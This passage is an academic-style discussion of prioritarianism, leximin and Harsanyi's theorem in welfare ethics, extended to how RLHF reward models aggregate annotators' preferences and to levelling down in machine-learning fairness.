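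In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) replies that the objection doesn't need the Slogan. We can believe that deserved punishment would be good even if it helps nobody, and still see nothing good in everyone's going blind. Temkin answers that, without the Slogan, the critic is only denying what egalitarians assert, and "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument." That seems right, but it does little to restore confidence in telic egalitarianism, because people who see nothing good in the blinding still have a reason to reject that view, even if they can't derive their reaction from a general principle.

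Temkin also reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that prioritarians are in a similar position. Suppose we can raise one person from 10 to 20 or another from 80 to 90. Prioritarians think the first change improves the outcome more, although the two gains are equal. So they accept that the value of an outcome depends on something besides how much it benefits people, which goes against the thought behind the Slogan. Temkin is not completely sure what to make of the argument. It works against anyone who became a prioritarian because they accepted the Slogan, but Parfit did not, and his view never treats a loss that helps nobody as good in any way. The argument applies equally to leximin, which also ranks the first change higher.

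Parfit concluded in the original lecture that the objection has "great force, but is not, I think, decisive." In 2012 he still thought it was not absurd to see something good in everyone's becoming equally badly off.

### Tom, Ted and Harsanyi's theorem

The Priority View has a problem of its own when we don't know who will be badly off. In Parfit's Case Two, either Tom is badly off and Ted is well off, or the reverse, with equal probability. Everyone else is at 50. We must choose between acts X and Y without knowing what either man would prefer.

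| Act | If Tom is badly off | If Ted is badly off | Expected welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Tom 20, Ted 80 | Tom 80, Ted 20 | 50 |
| Y | Tom 10, Ted 91 | Tom 91, Ted 10 | 50.5 |

Y gives each man a better prospect. But X will certainly leave the badly-off man at 20 instead of 10, and the other man 11 worse off. Leximin therefore favours X, and so does the Priority View unless it gives only very slight extra weight to the worse off. Both views can require an act that is expectably worse for everyone it affects. Parfit credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with first pointing out this conflict for prioritarians.

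Harsanyi published a closely related theorem in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and so does the moral ranking of those prospects. Suppose also that two prospects rank equally if everyone is indifferent between them. Harsanyi proved that the moral ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the ranking also treats everyone alike and counts a gain to anyone as an improvement, the weights are equal and positive, and the result is utilitarianism.

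If a coin toss decides which of Tom and Ted gets a welfare of 20 and which gets 80, each has an expected welfare of 50. If they care only about expected welfare, both are indifferent between the toss and 50 each for certain, so the toss is as good as (50, 50). But it makes no moral difference which man gets 80, so the two results of the toss are equally good, and each must be as good as the toss. Therefore (20, 80) is as good as (50, 50). The same reasoning works for any two people and any pair of outcomes with the same sum.

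Anyone who ranks (50, 50) above (20, 80), including a defender of leximin, has to reject a step. One can deny, as Sen did, that the utilities in the theorem measure welfare. Parfit instead rejects the assumption that an act must be better if it gives everyone a better prospect. He thinks we confuse it with the much more plausible claim that an act must be better if it will actually be better for everyone. In Case Two, we know that Y will be worse for one of the men and that he will be the one who is badly off.

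### The case of Tom alone

This defence is less convincing when a choice affects only one person. Suppose Tom is equally likely to be badly off or well off. X would leave him at 20 or 80, and Y at 10 or 91. With the same weights as before, prioritarians again choose X, although Y gives him the better prospect and nobody else is affected.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that this is a mistake, at least if we set aside how Tom compares with other people. If we choose Y and he turns out badly off, we can tell him that we took the risk for his own sake. We can't say that to someone who lost out so that another person could gain. They think prioritarians weigh one person's possible lives as if they belonged to different people, and so ignore the unity of a person, whose possible gains can make up for their possible losses.

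Parfit answers that Tom's prospects are exactly the same here as in Case Two. If Tom could complain about Y there, it is hard to see why he couldn't here. Parfit adds that we should be cautious when choosing for somebody whose wishes we don't know, and that if Tom could tell us he preferred Y, we should respect that. But anyone who is sure that Y is right for Tom alone could instead conclude that Y is right in Case Two as well, which is what a utilitarian would say.

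Otsuka and Voorhoeve also argue that the relative weight of gains and losses should change when they fall to different people. They think that denying this means denying that the separateness of persons matters morally. Suppose Jack is 40 and unconscious, and doctors can give him either a treatment that lets him live to 70 or one with equal chances of letting him live to 60 or 90. A prioritarian thinks the gamble is only just worth taking. In a second case, the doctors can let both Jack and Jill live to 70, or take a gamble with two equally likely results: Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. The possible loss is still ten years and the possible gain twenty, but now Jack bears the risk and only Jill can gain.

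Parfit agrees that the second gamble may be wrong even if the first is right, and thinks prioritarians can explain why by giving extra weight to people with worse prospects, as well as to people who end up worse off. The first gamble raises Jack's life expectancy to 75, while the second lowers his to 65 and raises Jill's to 80. This explains the difference, but Parfit had also recommended the Priority View for being simpler than most egalitarian views, and it now needs weights for prospects, weights for outcomes and a way to combine them.

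Leximin can't settle the choice between X and Y for Tom alone without a further rule for weighing chances. X leads to the better outcome if he is badly off and Y does if he is well off, but leximin only ranks outcomes and doesn't measure how much better one is than another. The objection therefore doesn't count directly against leximin, but only because leximin by itself doesn't cover choices under uncertainty.

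### The cost of giving up absolute priority

Under leximin, no number of gains to people at 100 can outweigh one person's fall from 10 to 1, but on the Priority View, a large enough number always can. The table shows how many people at 100 would each have to gain one unit to outweigh that fall.

| Value given to welfare u | People needed to outweigh the fall |
|---|---|
| u (utilitarianism) | 10 |
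| Square root of u | 44 |
| Logarithm of u | 232 |
| −1/u | 9,091 |
| Leximin | No number is enough |

With −1/u, which is Arrow's function with a = 1, the fall lowers the value of the outcome by 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Each gain raises it by 1/100 − 1/101, or 1/10,100, so 9,090 gains exactly balance the loss and 9,091 outweigh it. With a = 2, about half a million people must gain to outweigh the fall, and the number is finite for every finite a. Smaller gains can also outweigh the fall if enough people receive them. With −1/u, a little over 900,000 people gaining a hundredth of a unit each would be enough.

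Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden show in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) that it is hard to hold a view between the two, on which trivial gains to the best off never outweigh a serious loss to the worst off, but large gains can outweigh a trivial loss. They prove that anyone who refuses to let tiny gains to the well off justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, and who accepts replication invariance, must also accept maximin. Replication invariance requires that the ranking of two outcomes stay the same if we add the same number of copies of every person to both.

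Suppose there are two people at (1, 100), and that raising someone from 1 to 1.1 is worth a loss of 0.01 to each of the best off, however many of them there are. Now copy the pair to get 5,000 people at 1 and 5,000 at 100. Raise the people at 1 to 1.1 one at a time, with everyone in the better-off group losing 0.01 at each step. If each step is an improvement, so is the whole series. By the end, everyone in the better-off group has lost 50 units, so 5,000 people at 1.1 and 5,000 at 50 is better than the starting point. If we remove the copies, (1.1, 50) is better than (1, 100). The argument would still work if the worse-off person gained far less than 0.1, with smaller losses at each step and more copies.

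In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne show that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy five conditions together. First, an outcome that is better for everyone must rank higher. Second, the ranking must not be circular. Third, copying the population must not change the ranking. Fourth, a given gain to a worst-off person must outweigh some small enough loss to each of the best off, however many of them there are. Fifth, a small enough loss to one person must be worth accepting for large enough gains to everyone else. Leximin fails the fifth condition. Utilitarianism and the Priority View fail the fourth, because they allow small gains to enough of the best off to outweigh the claims of the worst off.

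The conflict remains even if we require this protection only between people below some low level and people above some high one. So we can't avoid it by replying that the protection is too strong when the worst off are already very rich, or when the best off are poor too.

Dropping the condition about copying avoids the conflict. Fleurbaey and colleagues give the example of a rule that weights the best-off person's welfare by 1, the next person's by 2, the next by 4, and so on down to the worst off. Since the worst-off person's weight is greater than all the others combined, a gain to that person outweighs any number of losses to others if no single loss is larger than the gain. But a large enough gain to the others can still outweigh a small loss to the worst off. The rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. When each person is duplicated, it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10),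 by 75 to 66. Fleurbaey and colleagues find this reversal hard to accept, since the only change is that there are twice as many people at each welfare level.

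## Knowing who is worst off, from Arrow's haemophiliac to AI reward models

Every example so far has stipulated how well off each person is, but with real people somebody has to find out. Arrow gives the case of a haemophiliac who, in 1973, needed about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. Suppose this person and a healthy neighbour each have an income of $10,000. If income measures how well off they are, they are equally well off and leximin favours neither. If we first subtract the cost of treatment, the haemophiliac has $6,000 left and is clearly worse off.

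Rawls's index of primary goods is meant to spare us questions about how satisfied people are. Arrow teases him that, on this view, someone content with water and soy flour is as well off as someone desperate without old claret and plovers' eggs, if they have the same income. Many people will accept that, since claret is a luxury. That reason doesn't apply to haemophilia, and Arrow points out that Rawls would have to add health to his list to deal with it.

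An index with more than one good needs weights. Suppose one person scores 10 for income and 4 for health, and another scores 7 and 6. If the two goods count equally, the totals are 14 and 13, and the second person is worse off. If health counts double, the totals are 18 and 19, and the first person is worse off. Arrow thinks choosing the weights is in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction, the comparison the index was meant to avoid. He adds that if we could reduce everything to a single good, utilitarians could use the same shortcut.

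### Imagining another person's life

Harsanyi thinks we can compare people's welfare directly by imagining ourselves in someone else's physical, economic and social position, with that person's tastes. For example, to judge whether a menu with a lot of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, we have to ask whether they like fish, not whether we do.

Harsanyi justifies comparisons between people by arguing that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If you had someone else's biological inheritance and life history, you would presumably have their tastes too, so comparing yourself with them means comparing two lives that you could have had. He admits that we know too little about the laws and about other people to avoid considerable error, but he says the same of many other practical judgements. He also thinks we make these comparisons all the time, for example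 when we decide which friend would enjoy a present more.

The method works well enough for the haemophiliac, since almost anyone who imagines both lives will say who is worse off. It is harder to see what would settle a real disagreement. Arrow objects that people's choices show which options they rank higher, but not how well off they are. Even laws that predicted a person's every choice would not show how well off that person is, so Harsanyi needs laws about welfare itself.

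### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Arrow concedes that maximin has one advantage over summing utilities. Maximin only requires us to judge whether one person is better or worse off than another (level comparability), while summing utilities requires us to judge whether one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's (unit comparability).

D'Aspremont and Gevers define the difference precisely by asking which changes to the numbers should leave the ranking the same. If we can compare only levels, the ranking should stay the same when we apply one increasing function, such as cubing, to everyone's numbers, because whoever was worse off still is. If we can compare only gains, it should stay the same when we add a different constant to each person's numbers, because every gain and loss stays the same size. The table shows how these changes affect two options, P and Q, for two people.

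| Numbers used | P | Q | Higher sum | Leximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (1, 1.5) | Q | Q |
| Everyone's cubed | (8, 0) | (1, 3.375) | P | Q |
| 3 added to person 2's | (2, 3) | (1, 4.5) | Q | P |

After cubing, person 1 is 7 units better off under P and person 2 is only 3.375 units better off under Q, so P now has the larger sum. Adding 3 to person 2's numbers makes person 1 the worse off under both options, so leximin switches to P.

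Leximin and utilitarianism otherwise have a lot in common. Both satisfy the Pareto principle, ignore people's names, and rank two options only by people's welfare in those two. Neither gives any influence to people whom the choice does not affect. Both also satisfy a minimal equity condition, which excludes only leximax, the rule that puts the best off first. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that leximin is the only rule that meets these requirements if the ranking must stay the same when we apply the same increasing transformation to everyone's welfare numbers. They also prove that utilitarianism is the only one if the ranking must instead stay the same when we change the unit for everyone and add a different constant to each person's numbers.

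D'Aspremont and Gevers think the saving in information that might suggest adopting leximin is "illusory", because once we allow comparisons between people at all, the natural assumption is that we can compare both levels and gains. Harsanyi's method, if it works, would let us compare both. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reports that if we can compare both and there are three or more people, the shared requirements leave only leximin and rules that follow the sum whenever two sums differ.

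The Priority View is not on that list, because it needs still more information. Suppose the value of a person's welfare is its square root. Then (4, 4) ranks above (1, 8), by 4 to 3.83. Adding 5 to everyone's numbers changes no comparison of levels or gains, but (9, 9) now ranks below (6, 13), by 6 to 6.06. Anyone who uses square roots therefore has to know where zero is. Blackorby and Bossert describe another formula, based on exponentials, that needs a fixed unit instead of a fixed zero, because doubling everyone's numbers can change its ranking.

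### What a reward model can measure

Developers of language models face a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how developers usually fit the scores, with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person chooses y over z is

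1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 1.5 gives about 82%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices as well as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Suppose P and Q are now two responses, and persons 1 and 2 are two groups of people, each with its own reward model. The formula predicts that the first group will pick P 73% of the time and the second will pick Q 82% of the time. Adding 3 to all the second group's scores changes neither prediction, so we couldn't learn from any number of comparisons whether to add it. But the same change made leximin switch from Q to P.

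Adding a constant to one group's scores does not change which option has the larger sum, but differences in how consistently people answer can. The fitted scores cannot separate consistency from strength of preference. Suppose the original numbers for P and Q are correct, but the first group answers with half as much random noise as the second. The fit will then put the first group's scores twice as far apart. P and Q become (4, 0) and (2, 1.5), and the sum wrongly favours P. So the sum requires noise in people's choices to have the same scale for everyone. Leximin requires more of this kind of data. It needs the same noise scale, because stretching one group's scores can change who is at the bottom, and it also needs a common zero.

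Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, make both assumptions explicitly. In their model, one reference option is worth 0 to everyone, and the noise has the same distribution for everyone. They want to find average utility, so the shared zero doesn't affect their ranking, but a leximin ranking would depend on it.

Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot serve egalitarian objectives, because a population of indifferent people and one split evenly between strong opposing preferences can give the same results. They also report that two comparisons per person can, under some conditions, reveal enough to optimise any welfare function. But the work behind this second claim treats a score as a weighted sum of a response's features, so the choice of features sets where zero falls. Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words, and one person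 gives it a weight of 1 and another a weight of −1. Responses of 100 and 300 words score (1, −1) and (3, −3), so leximin picks the shorter one. If we measure length from a standard of 500 words instead, the same responses score (−4, 4) and (−2, 2), and leximin picks the longer one. Both ways of measuring length fit the two people's choices equally well.

Another way to get a zero is to rescale each group's scores so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1. Rawls criticised this kind of procedure, and Harsanyi agreed that it needs arbitrary moral assumptions. P and Q would become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both rules would rank them equally even if one group cared a hundred times as much as the other.

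### Why protect the worst-off group?

A single reward model can almost completely fail to reflect a minority's preferences. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people slightly prefer the first of two options and 30% strongly prefer the second. The second option is worth 0 to everyone, while the first is worth 1 to the majority and −10 to the minority. The first option is chosen in about 51% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on everyone's pooled answers scores it higher, and would still do so if that option were worth −1,000 to the minority.

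The true average for the first option is −2.3, so a utilitarian would choose the second, and averaging is not really at fault. The problem arises because pooled answers record how often people prefer something, but very little about how much. Aouad and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict only which option most people choose, and prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with AI personas modelled on real users, disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. But the method wouldn't help the minority in the example, since most answers still favour the first option.

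Even a correct average can go against a minority. If the first option were worth −2 to the 30% instead of −10, its average would be 0.1 and it would win. Anyone who thinks the minority still has a strong complaint needs a rule that gives the worse off some priority.

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues sort annotators into groups with similar preferences and fit a reward model to each group. They then apply maximin to the groups by training the language model to maximize the lowest group's expected score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested the method on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both very small by current standards. Compared with standard training, it improved win rates by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making the majority's results worse.

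A win rate compares responses from one group's point of view, so it doesn't depend on where zero is on that group's scores, but the training objective does. If we add 3 to one group's scores, the method may stop protecting that group, even though the scores fit its members' answers just as well. The experiments are good evidence that the method can help minorities, but they don't show that it can identify the worst-off group.

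### Proportional shares and welfare floors

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that methods of this kind generally require knowing which group each annotator belongs to, although MaxMin-RLHF estimates the groups from the data. They propose giving each group's favourite response a share of the outputs that reflects the group's size. If 51% of people favour one answer and 49% another, a model trained the standard way always gives the first answer unless something keeps it close to its starting point. A proportional model would give the first answer about 51% of the time and the second about 49%. With more than two answers, pairwise choices may not reveal the exact size of each group, so their method guarantees each group only some fraction of its share.

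Proportional shares avoid the problem of the missing zero because they do not require comparing welfare between groups. But they also ignore how much each group stands to gain or lose. If the usual answer is dangerous for 1% of people, those people may get the answer they need only about 1% of the time.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, still compare people, but by how much better each person does under a model than under a coin toss between the two responses. Any constant added to someone's scores then cancels out, so P always gives the two groups (0.5, −0.75), Q always gives them (−0.5, 0.75), and leximin chooses Q.

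The drawback is that the worst off are now the people who gain least. If one person starts at 10 and gains 2, and another starts at 80 and gains 1, the second person gets priority. That is hard to justify if we care about the worst off because their lives are going badly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise the sum of these gains subject to a floor for each person. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than under the coin toss. If they set the floor at the highest level everyone can reach together, they get a maximin solution, with the sum breaking ties. This is close to leximin but can choose differently. Between (1, 2, 9) and (1, 4, 4), the sum favours the first, whereas leximin favours the second because the second-worst-off person gets 4 rather than 2.

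### When one person's score decides the result

Arrow describes someone who cannot get much pleasure from anything, for psychological or physical reasons. This person may well be the worst off, and maximin would then base policy on them, even though extra income does them little good. With reward models, a careless annotator can look like this person, because clicking almost at random produces scores that are very close together, so every model seems to do almost nothing for them.

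Suppose no model can give this annotator a measured gain of more than 0.01. Under maximin, a model that gives them 0.01 and everyone else 0.02 is better than one that gives them 0.009 and everyone else 5. The annotator gets absolute priority, even though they may not be badly off. If models were ranked by total gain instead, the same error would hardly matter.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several floors on the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language-model responses. Under both RLHF and the sum, some people did worse than under a coin toss. Floors limited these losses but reduced the average gain, and higher floors reduced it more. This reduction came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. They may have unusual needs or may have answered carelessly, and we can't tell which from their fitted scores alone. Grouping people reduces the influence of a careless annotator,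 but it can also hide someone with rare needs in a group average.

### Levelling down in machine learning

Some developers instead try to protect disadvantaged groups by requiring a system to perform equally well for every group. Suppose a screening system detects a disease in 90% of patients who have it in one group and 80% in another. A developer can meet the requirement by lowering detection to 75% in both. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness measures lead to this sort of levelling down. Zietlow and colleagues (2022) had already found it in image classifiers, where the fairness methods they tested made performance worse for every group, most of all for the best-performing groups.

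The levelling-down objection matters in practice here, because patients are harmed and nobody benefits. Maximin and leximin avoid it, because both rank (80, 90) above (75, 75). Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell recommend setting a minimum level of performance for each group instead. If the minimum detection rate were 85%, for example, the developer would have to find more cases in the second group and could not meet the minimum by missing cases in the first.
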